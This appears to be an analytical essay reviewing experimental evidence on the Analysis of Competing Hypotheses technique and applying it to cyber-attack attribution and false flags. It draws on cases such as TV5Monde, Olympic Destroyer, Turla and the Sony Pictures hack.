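The tribes problem gave analysts exact, reliable numbers, which they rarely have at work. Karvetski and Mandel therefore used vaguer evidence to test ACH on 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online. They judged whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check, which described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants, coded on a scale that included A1 (completely reliable source, completely credible claim) and F3 (reliability unknown, claim possibly true). TrendAI uses similar codes for its attribution evidence.

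Because the suspects were invented, there were no true answers to check judgments against, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether each person's judgments were consistent with each other. Before seeing the cases, participants stated the probability they attached to each phrase and code. This let the experimenters use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person's numbers implied.

ACH made no difference to how closely people's answers followed those calculations. With or without it, participants were far too cautious. By their own numbers, their answers should have been 33 percentage points away from 50% on average, but they were only 13 points away. Their probabilities for the two answers also tended to add up to more than 100%, and ACH did not correct that.

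The six cases formed three pairs. The second case in each pair swapped the roles of gang member and street artist, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. People using ACH were off by 0.22 on average and the others by 0.18, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. This result poorly supports the common belief that a written procedure makes analysts more reliable. It also suggests that two matrices by the same analyst could differ somewhat for no good reason.

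ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. When they judged a source to be no better than a coin toss, its claim still shifted their matrix about a third as far as a claim they considered certain. In an attribution, a rumour that state A was responsible might improve A's score merely because it has a row in the matrix. But the group that did not use ACH filled in no matrix, so the experiment does not show whether people without ACH give such evidence less weight.

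The main weaknesses are that the participants were not analysts and that their ACH training consisted of one slide and some instructions along the way. Participants also considered only two hypotheses. Heuer designed the matrix for problems with too many hypotheses and too much evidence to keep in mind, so this was a poor test of its benefits.

### Favourite suspects

In 2019 Martha Whitesmith tested more directly for bias, using the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff and a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes how much weight people give it. The experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Whitesmith also found that the possibility of deception influenced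 people's judgements of credibility more than any other factor, so results from problems that exclude deception may not apply to problems that include it.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with one main suspect and a list of 24 questions to choose from. Some students learned about ACH, and the others received general information about biases. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and gave similar estimates of the suspect's guilt, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix at all.

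Another experiment, on 161 students and staff at a British university, varied only how the evidence was laid out. The experimenters had already judged how well each item of evidence fitted two hypotheses. When a table listed the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top, most people chose the answer that took contrary evidence into account. When the table followed ACH's layout, with hypotheses across the top, or when the evidence appeared as plain text, most chose the answer that looked best on supporting evidence alone. This may be because people find it easier to read the evidence for one hypothesis at a time along a row. The finding comes from a single problem, but an agency could easily switch the rows and columns.

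The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. The participants had no emotional or professional stake in the answer, so they may do worse in their actual work. But if most analysts already weigh both sides, ACH has less bias to correct than Heuer supposed.

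Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, did give participants a stake. They recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German courts assess witnesses. The participants acted as expert witnesses in a child abuse case, and each received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. The researchers tested whether participants would favour the side that hired them. An analyst at a security company or government agency also has an employer with interests, so this experiment is closer to attribution than the tribes problem is, despite its subject.

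Half the participants used ACH to compare three explanations: the statement was true, it was a deliberate lie, or other people had influenced the witness. The rest followed the standard German procedure, which also requires experts to test alternative explanations but does not prescribe a matrix.

Participants hired by the defence chose evidence more hostile to the witness than those hired by the victim's lawyer did. On a scale from −1 (all hostile) to +1 (all favourable), the two sides differed by 0.14 without ACH and by 0.23 with it. ACH did not close the gap, and the apparent widening could easily be due to chance. It also had no significant effect on how credible participants found the witness.

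The bias was weak, and almost everyone chose mostly hostile evidence, which left little room for improvement. Otzipka and Volbert had also planned for 206 participants but could not find enough people who knew the field. The comparison is still useful because ODNI already requires American analysts to assess alternative hypotheses. An agency deciding whether to require ACH therefore needs to know what the matrix adds to that, which in this experiment was nothing detectable.

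### The 2024 review and the defence of ACH

Mandel and colleagues quote a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart, which credited ACH with "a highly credible evidence base", and call that conclusion unwarranted. They are right, given how small the early studies were.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, is much less favourable. They found six experiments, reported in seven articles, and concluded that the technique does little or nothing to improve analysts' judgement overall and could even worsen it, although parts of the method might help. They advise agencies not to make ACH training or use compulsory.

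Mandel is an author of several of the experiments and has long criticized ACH, so this review is not neutral. But Whitesmith, Maegherman and colleagues, and Otzipka and Volbert are separate teams, and none of them found that ACH reduced bias. The conclusion that ACH has little or no measured benefit therefore seems sound. The claim that it does harm depends much more on work by Mandel and his co-authors.

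Defenders of ACH can reply that half a day of training, an emailed tutorial or a single slide may not be enough to teach its eight steps. No experiment has followed analysts who have used ACH for years. But agencies also give their own staff little training, and the British analysts' half-day was their organisation's normal course. If ACH needs much more practice than that, the agencies that adopted it have mostly not provided it.

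A related complaint is that most of the British analysts using ACH ignored its scoring rule, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it, not as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues accept this and call for a test of ACH as designed. They also cite a 2007 report that US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. A technique that trained people won't follow has a practical problem, even if it is sound in theory. The scoring rule also discards supporting evidence, so it is far from clear that following it would have improved the British analysts' answers.

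Applying a rule consistently may matter more than which rule analysts use. Among the British analysts whose working the researchers could check, four of the five who rated evidence the same way throughout chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who rated it inconsistently. Four of the five consistent analysts had not used ACH. The sample is very small, but it gives no reason to think that ACH is the best way to make people consistent.

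Defenders also object that the **problems were artificial**. Dhami and colleagues and Mandel and colleagues both reply, in essence, that if ACH does not help with neat problems, there is no reason to expect it to help with messy ones. That inference is hasty because the experimenters supplied the hypotheses, whereas a large part of Heuer's case was that analysts fail to think of the right one. The experimenters also supplied nearly all the evidence, so participants had little chance to notice gaps, and the truth serum ruled out deception. Even if ACH does not help people combine 12 percentages, it could still prompt an analyst to consider a false flag.

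Nobody has shown that ACH does this either. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith pooled earlier experiments and found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. If they work the same way, ACH's failure to reduce confirmation bias in other settings is also evidence against using it for that purpose in intelligence, even if the tribes problem is little evidence of how well ACH serves its other purposes.

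The least tested defence of ACH is that it helps teams. Heuer recommended it as a way for colleagues to find out exactly where they disagree, but nearly all these experiments used people working alone. Convertino's student groups are the exception, but they had no comparison group. This is the most important gap for security companies with review boards, because a matrix might help a colleague spot a mistake even if it doesn't help its author.

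In the British experiment, intuition did at least as well as ACH, although intelligence professionals often say that an imperfect technique is better than leaving analysts to their intuition. Another approach is to train analysts to resist confirmation bias itself, which worked when Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested it on most of the national risk analysts in a European country, as reported in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier success with a video game that shows players their own bias and gives them feedback, with effects that lasted at least two months. Simple reminders are not enough. Otzipka and Volbert describe an experiment by Melanie Sauerland and colleagues in which mock experts who were told to consider evidence on both sides still favoured the side that had hired them.

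### From invented tribes to real intrusions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether ACH improves the attribution of cyber operations. The closest work, Lemay's *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making*, recommends that incident responders repeat ACH, using each round to look for evidence that would definitely disprove a hypothesis. This is sensible advice for questions investigators can check, such as whether an intruder is still in the network. It is harder to follow in attribution, where a single clue can rarely rule out a state. Lemay bases the proposal on the effects of bias in intelligence analysis and reports no trial of the method.

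*Prioritizing patterns in evidence* (Keatley, 2025) applied ACH to a real homicide to show how it could help detectives who have too many hypotheses. Like the WannaCry matrices, this shows that people can use ACH on a real case, but it has no comparison group that worked without ACH.

The finding about population shares probably applies to attribution too. The British analysts were given the exact figures, and most of those using ACH still left them out. An analyst investigating an intrusion has only a rough idea of how often states impersonate each other or how often criminals steal aircraft designs, and the matrix has no place for either estimate. These estimates are easier to forget than the figures in the experiment, and they matter at least as much to the answer. A company that wants to keep its matrix could add a line above it for the prior probability of each hypothesis.

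ACH's ability to direct attention to useful evidence may also carry over to attribution, where it would help because so much of the evidence isn't diagnostic. But the British analysts knew exactly how common each attribute was in each tribe. An analyst who has no idea how often other groups use a piece of malware can't tell how diagnostic it is, however carefully they work along its row of the matrix.

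The results are a bigger problem for the claim that ACH lets outsiders audit an attribution. Nine of the 25 ACH users drew a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. If a security company did the same, a reader could check every cell and still not learn why it named state A. Reviewers should therefore ask analysts to explain any difference between the matrix and the published judgement. Heuer's advice to add missing factors already implies this.

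Advocates also value ACH because it makes analysts name future observations that would change their minds. In the British experiment, 18 of the 25 ACH users named at least one future observation, and together they named 68. Of these, 22 would have supported the analyst's conclusion, 27 could have gone either way, and 19, fewer than a third, would have counted against it. ACH users therefore did not look only for confirmation. However, the experimenters did not ask the other group for such a list, so it is unclear whether ACH helped.

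The experiments provide the least evidence about long-standing expectations. Cheikes and colleagues created a favourite hypothesis with 30 items of evidence, and Otzipka and Volbert tried to create one with a letter and a summary of a phone call. An analyst who has spent ten years tracking state A's hackers has a much stronger belief, and often better reasons for it. ACH might help such an analyst more because there is more bias to remove, or less because the analyst is surer of every rating.

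A proper test would have teams of attribution analysts work through the files of old intrusions, with and without ACH, and compare their answers with what investigators later established. Suitable cases are hard to find because the culprit must be known from stronger evidence than the technical clues, such as a confession or a conviction, and the analysts must not recognise the case. Well-documented intrusions are famous in the profession, so the experimenters would probably have to disguise them or invent new ones, and defenders of ACH could then object again that the problems were artificial.

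## Can the method withstand planted evidence?

ACH ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them, which a forger can exploit. State A can frame state B just by leaving traces that fit B and nobody else, without building a strong case against B. The analysts will count those traces as evidence against every other suspect on their list, including A.

Heuer's remedy is to add deception to the list of hypotheses, but analysts may then be unable to reject it. As in the aircraft example, traces of B never count against an impostor posing as B. If the analysts also explain every clue that doesn't fit B as the impostor's mistake, the deception hypothesis never gets a minus.

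### TV5Monde and the Cyber Caliphate

On 8 April 2015, intruders took all 11 channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde off air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts under the name "Cyber Caliphate". The Independent's *TV5Monde hack* reports that the French government spoke of a "terrorist attack". Davis and colleagues point out that the motive also seemed to fit, because Islamic State wanted to spread fear in European cities.

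France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, was more careful. It declined to name an origin with certainty in its press release the following evening, *Attaque informatique contre TV5 Monde* (2015). But the release also described the attack as a method of propaganda in an information war against the media, which sounds more like the work of jihadists than of a spy agency.

ANSSI then sent technical indicators from the case to 43 media organisations. The magazine L'Express showed them to the security company Trend Micro, which recognised malware used by APT28, a threat group that analysts tie to Russia. Trend Micro's Rik Ferguson, in *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate*, set out three explanations:

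- APT28 and a group of jihadists had broken in separately.
- APT28 had passed what it stole to jihadists. Ferguson thought this highly unlikely, because APT28 had itself targeted Chechen separatists and Islamic extremists.
- APT28 had done everything and put the blame on jihadists. Ferguson thought this out of character.

Ferguson thought two separate break-ins were more likely. A broadcaster was a normal target for APT28, and jihadists had obvious reasons to attack a French one in 2015.

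The malware could not distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them put APT28 in the network. The website where the Cyber Caliphate had published its material changed minds. According to The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015), the site was on the same block of internet addresses as APT28's infrastructure and used the same name server. That tied APT28 to the claim of responsibility as well as to the break-in, though not conclusively, since strangers can rent neighbouring addresses. FireEye added that somebody had typed the attack code on a Cyrillic keyboard during Moscow working hours. Those traces are easy to fake, but someone trying to frame Islamic State had no reason to plant them.

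The preparation also did not seem to fit the Cyber Caliphate. ANSSI's investigators found that the intruders had been moving through the network since January. Softpedia's *TV5Monde General Director reveals more details* notes that they had also targeted a Dutch company to learn about the studio's remote-controlled cameras, whereas earlier Cyber Caliphate attacks had only defaced websites. France took ten years to accuse Russia formally, in its Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

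An ACH matrix would have helped a little on the first day. The slogans, the target and the timing fit a state posing as jihadists as well as they fit real jihadists, so analysts who had listed both hypotheses would have had no reason to reject either.

By June, a matrix might have misled them. Ferguson had listed the false flag as a hypothesis, as ACH's first step requires. But "out of character" would have counted against it in the matrix, even though it turned out to be the right answer. Nothing would have counted against the hypothesis of two separate intruders acting by coincidence, because it can explain almost any mixture of clues. ACH has no penalty for a hypothesis that needs two break-ins at one broadcaster. An analyst using Bayes' rule would have to multiply the probabilities of the two break-ins, which lowers the prior.

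### Olympic Destroyer and the copied header

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware spread through networks connected with the Games. It knocked out Wi-Fi, display screens and the website where visitors printed their tickets, and it stopped the ski lifts at one resort.

*OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, recounts the confusion that followed. Cisco's research group, Talos, noticed techniques that also appeared in NotPetya and BadRabbit, two attacks that the British government blames on Russia. The Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese groups. Other researchers saw similarities to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Microsoft reported finding a known attack tool in the malware but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. In *Targeting of Olympic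 Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), Recorded Future declined to name anyone and suggested that such a mixture of overlaps might indicate a false flag.

Talos then published something close to an ACH matrix in prose. It went through the suspects and asked how each clue could have got there if the suspect was innocent:

- The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Lazarus had used one called evtchk.bat in a bank theft. It also wiped large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus tool. But both details were already public.
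- It shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by the Chinese group APT3. That tool was itself based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download.
- It generated encryption keys with a function that Intezer had seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. Talos had no innocent explanation for this one.
- It loaded pieces of a published attack program and never used them. They could have been bait for analysts or the remains of an abandoned feature.

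Talos concluded that the evidence didn't allow an unambiguous attribution.

Kaspersky had meanwhile found a much stronger clue. Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden list, called the Rich header, of the tools and versions used to build them. The header in the part of the malware that wiped files was identical to one from a Lazarus tool and matched no other file known to Kaspersky, clean or malicious.

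The table shows what ACH might have made of the evidence at that point. The ratings are illustrative.

| Evidence | Lazarus | Another group, undisguised | Another group posing as Lazarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes files the way a Lazarus tool does | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Header matches Lazarus and nobody else | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Password is "123", though Lazarus used 30 characters or more | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kim Jong-un's sister was at the ceremony | −1 | 0 | 0 |
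| **Total** | **−2** | **−3** | **0** |

Without the last column, the table favors Lazarus, as the forger intended. Adding the column makes the impostor the favored explanation before anyone has examined the header, based on carelessness about a password and a guess about North Korean diplomacy. That answer is right but poorly supported, because the table would look exactly the same if Lazarus really had attacked the Games and been careless about the password.

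Kaspersky's researchers did better by checking the header against the program it came in. According to Securelist, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and it opened with startup code that only the 2010 version of the toolkit produces. No standard build could give that combination, so somebody must have copied the header from a Lazarus file.

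They also found a second copy of the wiper, which the attackers had apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack began. In this copy, the attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. Its header was genuine; the attackers seem to have been in such a hurry that they forgot to fake it.

Kaspersky has given two accounts of how its researchers discovered the forgery. In its announcement, it says they had provisionally concluded that Lazarus was responsible, until the motive and the unfamiliar habits made them look again. In its technical article, it says the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning". The first account, which is less flattering, seems likelier. If it is right, an expectation about North Korea's motives prompted the check that exposed the forgery, so such expectations can help as well as mislead.

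The discovery that the header had been copied nearly ruled out Lazarus. Kaspersky considered but rejected the idea that Lazarus had forged its own fingerprint to look framed. That plan would have depended on investigators being skilled enough to spot the forgery, which an attacker cannot know in advance, and Lazarus had no evident reason to attack the Games. But the header contained no evidence of who had copied it. The attackers' choice of internet services resembled APT28's, but Kaspersky wondered whether someone was framing APT28 too.

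The attribution came from governments. CyberScoop, a news site, relayed a Washington Post story in which American intelligence officials blamed the GRU and said it had disguised the attack as North Korean. Kaspersky dismissed reports from anonymous officials as rumour. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the UK government named the GRU's Unit 74455, put the probability that it was responsible at 95% or more, and said it had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. On the same day, in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice accused two of the unit's officers of writing parts of the malware. Neither announcement explains how investigators identified the unit. Researchers call it Sandworm and track it separately from APT28, so the choice of internet services, which had pointed to APT28, indicated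 the right agency but the wrong group within it.

ACH with a deception column would therefore have prevented a false accusation against North Korea, but it could not have identified Russia's Unit 74455 as the attacker, because a Chinese or American team posing as Lazarus would have scored the same as a Russian one.

### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla, a spying group that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suspected of being based in Russia, achieved a similar effect without forging anything. In late 2017 and early 2018, the NCSC published advisories on Turla's use of two tools, Neuron and Nautilus. Investigators had found them on victims' computers alongside Snake, Turla's established malware, so readers had good reason to think the tools were Turla's own.

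The NCSC revised that account in *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), which it wrote with support from the American NSA. It judged that the tools were very likely Iranian and that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

Investigators had found more victims, many in the Middle East and some without any trace of Snake. The order of events on certain machines did most to change their assessment. Someone using an address that researchers linked to Iranian hackers had installed the tool first, and Turla's servers had connected to it later. Turla needed the Iranians' cryptographic keys to give the tool instructions.

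Those facts would also fit an Iranian group that was lending its tools to Turla. The best evidence against cooperation was a log from one victim's network, which showed that Turla had used the network to scan more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor. A partner could have asked the Iranian group for a list of infected addresses. Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's servers and copied its files, including recordings of what its operators typed. SecurityWeek notes that the security company Symantec had suspected a hostile takeover a few months earlier.

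The NCSC thought that Turla wanted more access to interesting victims, and did not suggest that Turla was trying to get Iran blamed. Hijacking can still be worse for the analyst than forgery. The Iranian tools and servers were real, so a check like the one that exposed the copied header would have found nothing wrong.

It can also cause mistakes in both directions. In 2018 a victim who found Neuron and looked it up could have blamed Russia for an Iranian break-in. Another victim, whose computer downloaded Turla's malware on instructions from an Iranian server, could have blamed Iran for a Russian one.

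A normal ACH matrix would probably have misled the analysts here because it allows for only one culprit, and some of these victims had two intruders using the same implant. Adding columns for cooperation and hijacking would have helped, but Neuron's presence is consistent with every column. Only the sequence of events distinguishes the hypotheses. The analysts would therefore have done better to attribute each step separately, asking who installed the tool and who used it next, than to ask who was behind the whole intrusion.

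The advisory described Turla's link to Russia only as suspected. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) named a unit of the FSB as the operator behind Turla's spying in France.

### A contest with known attackers

Few real intrusions have known culprits, so researchers can use data from hacking contests instead. In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) used recordings from the contest at the 2013 DEF CON conference, where 20 teams attacked each other's computers and defended their own. The recordings contained about 10 million attacks, and the researchers knew which team had launched each one.

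For each target, researchers trained four kinds of machine-learning program on the first 90% of the attacks and had them name the attacker in the rest. The best program was right 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing among the 19 possible attackers.

Nunes and colleagues call an attack deceptive when several teams used the same attack code against the same target. This is a loose use of the word, because the teams may have just copied what worked. The experiment is therefore about shared tools, as in the Turla case, and has little bearing on planted evidence like the copied header.

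Copied attacks caused most of the errors in the study. A program that made its mistakes at random would have produced much the same result, because copies by later users made up almost 90% of all the attacks.

They tried to fix the problem by restricting the training data. When they trained the program only on attacks by the team that had first used each piece of code, accuracy fell to 34%. When they instead kept the three teams that had used each piece most often, it rose to 42%, although accuracy for attacks on one team fell from 48% to 16%. Overall, the first user of a tool was a worse guide to the attacker than its most frequent users, which is a warning for anyone who attributes intrusions by working out who wrote the malware.

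A follow-up, *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), added a form of logic in which one argument can defeat another. Using it to shorten the list of suspects before the program chose among them raised accuracy from 37% to 62%. This is mildly encouraging for ACH, which also works by eliminating suspects. But the contest had a complete list of suspects and millions of past attacks labeled with the correct attacker, and nobody investigating a state has either.

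### Making a false flag testable

Any evidence is compatible with the claim that somebody planted it. A deception hypothesis is therefore worth a column only if it names who was posing as whom and the analysts work out what they should then expect to find. The three cases suggest checking how hard the fake would have been to produce, whether the traces agree with each other, and whether the forger made mistakes.

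| Trace | What it took to produce | What gave it away, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Caliphate slogans | Almost nothing | Where the group's website was hosted |
| Lazarus file name and wiping method | Reading published research | Checking whether the details were public before the attack |
| Lazarus header | A Lazarus file and knowledge of an undocumented format | Comparing the header with the program |
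| Genuine Iranian tools | Breaking into the Iranians' servers and stealing keys | The order in which each side connected |

A trace that anyone could have copied from a blog is weak evidence of who left it, while one that required stealing from a rival intelligence service leaves few candidates. But the difficulty of faking a trace changes over time. Davis and colleagues warn that if analysts come to treat one technical clue as decisive, sophisticated intruders will work on forging it. The Rich header shows that intruders may forge a clue even before analysts start relying on it. In ITPro's *Kaspersky: North Korea framed for Winter Olympics malware*, Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk says that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this evidence for attribution before. AI agents that can imitate a known group's habits would make other fakes easier too.

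The effort a false flag takes also has to make sense given what the forger wanted. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that false flags often aim less to fool intelligence services than to weaken public confidence in attribution, and so the political will to respond. A disguise that lasts a few weeks may be enough for that, so analysts shouldn't rule out a false flag merely because it was too crude to deceive the NSA. But intruders who only want to avoid blame may not need to frame anyone else. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* suggests that mimicry may be less necessary online than in physical operations, because technical clues are such an unreliable guide to the culprit. This is a reason to start with a fairly low prior for a false flag.

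Consistency is harder to fake than any single trace. Genuine traces match because the same people and tools produced them, while a forger has to remember every place where their own identity differs from the one they are imitating. The copied header did not match the code beneath it, and the Cyber Caliphate's slogans did not fit the months of preparation. Traces that point to several countries at once are weaker evidence of deception. Davis and colleagues describe a Russian-speaking group, known as Cloud Atlas, that left Arabic text, Hindi characters and a document from a Spanish speaker's computer, probably to confuse investigators. But attackers who borrow public code can also leave a mixture of traces, as Talos showed with Mimikatz.

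Forgers are most likely to make mistakes when they are in a hurry, so early versions, test files and last-minute replacements are worth looking for. A mistake could also be planted, and so could the clue that exposes it. In principle these bluffs could continue forever, but each extra layer takes more work and requires the forger to guess correctly how clever the investigators are.

Such a check can count for or against deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lazarus starts out nine times as likely as an impostor and leaves recognisable traces in 60% of its operations. An impostor plants some group's traces 90% of the time but has six groups to choose from, so the chance that the traces point to Lazarus is 15%. The traces are then four times as probable under Lazarus, and the odds in its favour rise to 36 to 1. ACH would have rated the traces 0 under both hypotheses. Rewriting the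 impostor hypothesis as "an impostor posing as Lazarus" after the traces turn up doesn't change the odds, because only one impostor in six would have picked Lazarus and the prior must be divided by six.

The analysts now compare the header with the code. Suppose the two conflict in 0.1% of genuine files and 30% of forged ones. If they conflict, the odds become about 8 to 1 in favour of an impostor. If they agree, the odds in favour of Lazarus rise from 36 to about 51 to 1. The second change is small because the header and code also agree in most forged files in this example. If an analyst instead treats agreement as proof of an even better forger, no result can count against forgery. The US Army analysts who dismissed contrary reports as enemy deception made a similar mistake. A team can guard against this mistake by writing down, before anyone opens the file, how each result would change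 the odds.

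## How far do expectations about rival states decide the answer?

In the Lazarus example, the analysts started by treating Lazarus as nine times as likely as an impostor. Real analysts mostly base such a figure on what they believe about the states involved. Those beliefs are often reasonable, because some states attack the same kinds of target repeatedly. An analyst who ignored this would repeat the mistake of the British analysts who ignored how common each tribe was.

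A prior is justified if the analyst could have written it down before seeing the evidence in the case and could defend it from a record of comparable cases. A prior can also cause bias, for example when the analyst interprets the evidence to fit it. An analyst who does this treats a Russian word in the code as a careless mistake if Russia is the suspect, and as deliberately planted if it isn't.

The other mistake is to count the same fact twice. In the invented theft of aircraft designs, suppose Ruth gave state A a 70% prior because A often steals from aircraft makers. She can't then count the choice of target as further evidence against A, because her prior already includes it. If she drops that row, her probability of a false flag rises from 3.4% to 6.7%.

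ACH offers some protection against double counting, since it has no prior and Heuer wants analysts to list their beliefs about a country's intentions in a separate row. But the same belief can still affect how the analyst rates every other row.

### How people assign blame

Miguel Gomez, a researcher at ETH Zurich, tested how expectations about rival states affect blame in *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations* (2019). He recruited participants online and gave them a scenario loosely based on the dispute between China and several Southeast Asian states. He told them how often states are behind cyber operations worldwide and how accurate attribution is, then asked them to estimate the probability that a suspected country was responsible for a damaging operation.

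Both facts matter, because even an accurate method will produce many false accusations if states are rarely responsible. Gomez calculated that someone who combined the two correctly would have answered less than 14.3%. Suppose, for example, that states are behind 4% of operations and attribution is right 80% of the time (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 operations, investigators would correctly blame a state for 32 and wrongly blame one for 192, so only 14.3% of their accusations would be right. The figure for any one country should be lower, because the 4% covers all states.

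Participants used the information but gave some of it more weight than the rest. According to Gomez, they were more likely to overestimate a country's responsibility if it had a history of belligerence, even when other information contradicted this. They also relied too much on whatever they read first. Those who read about the accuracy of attribution before the worldwide rate gave probabilities noticeably above that rate.

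The effect of order is clearer evidence of bias, because the same two facts should lead to the same answer in either order. The effect of reputation is harder to judge. A country that has attacked its neighbours before is more likely to be responsible than one that hasn't, and participants may have thought that a worldwide rate was a poor guide to an incident during a regional dispute. But if the worldwide rate does apply, no single country can be responsible more often than all states together.

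The participants were not officials or attribution analysts, so the size of these effects may differ in those groups. The order effect is still worrying, because attribution takes months and the first information to arrive is often speculation. Egloff, discussing work by the political scientist Schulzke, notes that people dislike not knowing who attacked them and tend to settle on a culprit before investigators have finished, based partly on existing hostilities.

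Expectations can also persist after a real attack. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. Those who had already found cyberattacks threatening felt significantly more threatened afterwards, while those who had thought them harmless became more certain that they were. The survey measured perceived threat rather than blame, but the result is a bad sign for attribution because the same event strengthened opposing views.

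Gomez recommends better training and tools for weighing evidence, and more information sharing between organisations whose analysts hold different beliefs. The second proposal looks more promising, because ACH did not reduce order effects in Whitesmith's experiment, while a colleague who initially suspects a different state has a reason to look for what the first analyst missed.

### How old accusations become new priors

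An analyst who wants a prior based on facts will probably count past attributions. Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* explains why that record is skewed. Intruders hide their tracks, and victims often keep quiet. Security companies see mainly their customers' networks. Most of the companies that investigate intruders are Western, and they rarely expose Western operations. They investigate for victims who can pay and for some political targets famous enough to advertise their skills, but most other victims get no investigation.

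Governments also choose which operations to attribute publicly. Davis and colleagues give the example of the theft of tens of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Many people believed China was responsible, but when the study appeared in 2017 the US government had still not publicly accused it, so a count of accusations would have missed the theft. Egloff points out that academics use the same public record as their baseline.

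The record can become more lopsided even if analysts make sensible judgements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders break into 100 aircraft companies in a year. State A is behind 40, and states B and C are behind 30 each. Investigators find strong evidence in half of each state's cases, so they solve 20 of A's and 15 each of B's and C's. In the other 50 cases the evidence doesn't favour any one state, and the analysts name A because it is the best single guess.

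The record now shows A behind 70 of the 100 break-ins. Analysts who take their prior from it next year will start from 70% instead of 40%. This raises the odds against A as much as a clue 3.5 times as probable if A was responsible as if another suspect was, even though nobody has found such a clue.

The analysts could avoid this by counting only the 50 solved cases, 40% of which were A's, as long as A's intrusions are no easier to solve than anyone else's. They could also record each unsolved case as 40% A, 30% B and 30% C. Published attributions rarely allow the second method, because they usually give only a name and sometimes a confidence level.

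An error in an old attribution also carries over when analysts link a new intrusion to the same threat group. Suppose there is an 80% chance that investigators named the right state the first time, and a 90% chance that the same people carried out the new intrusion. From this link alone, the chance that the state did both is only 72%. A second link of the same quality lowers it to 65%. Repeating the threat group's name doesn't raise the figure, though other evidence may.

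### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the preparations. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which seemed to support that suspicion.

Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. An FBI document in the National Security Archive's collection describes how agents used data from a court-ordered wiretap to get a warrant, and on 25 February searched the homes of two teenage suspects in California. The teenagers confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about a third person, in Israel.

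The suspicion of Iraq was based on its strong motive to attack, but Iraq had no known record of attacking by computer, whereas young hobbyists had been breaking into military computers for years. The timing was some evidence for Iraq, since hobbyists could have struck in any month, but it was much too weak to outweigh the difference in their records.

ACH would probably have helped here. Its first step would have put amateurs on the list of hypotheses, and the technical evidence gave no strong reason to remove them. ACH could not have identified the teenagers, because that took a wiretap. It would also have been a mistake to conclude from this case that teenagers are probably behind other intrusions, since Moonlight Maze, which came to light the same year, was the work of the Russian government.

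### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, malware disabled much of the network of Sony Pictures, which was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Over the next month, a group calling itself Guardians of Peace published films, internal documents and executives' emails.

People were already speculating about North Korea because of the film when, on 8 December, the group demanded that Sony stop showing it. Without that speculation, the demand would have been fairly good evidence that North Korea was responsible. But by then anyone who wanted to mislead investigators knew what to write, so the demand was weaker evidence.

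The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. It cited overlaps with the malware, infrastructure and tools of earlier attacks that it attributed to North Korea, but gave few specifics. So the public case depended on those earlier attributions, which outsiders couldn't check either.

Outside experts were divided. Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike said his company's own assessment supported the FBI. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was deeply sceptical. Two days before the FBI's statement, the journalist Kim Zetter had written that hacktivists were more likely. Kurt Stammberger of the security company Norse suspected an insider. Jeffrey Carr of Taia Global later argued that Russian hackers were in Sony's network, citing a Russian hacker who claimed to have worked for the Russian state.

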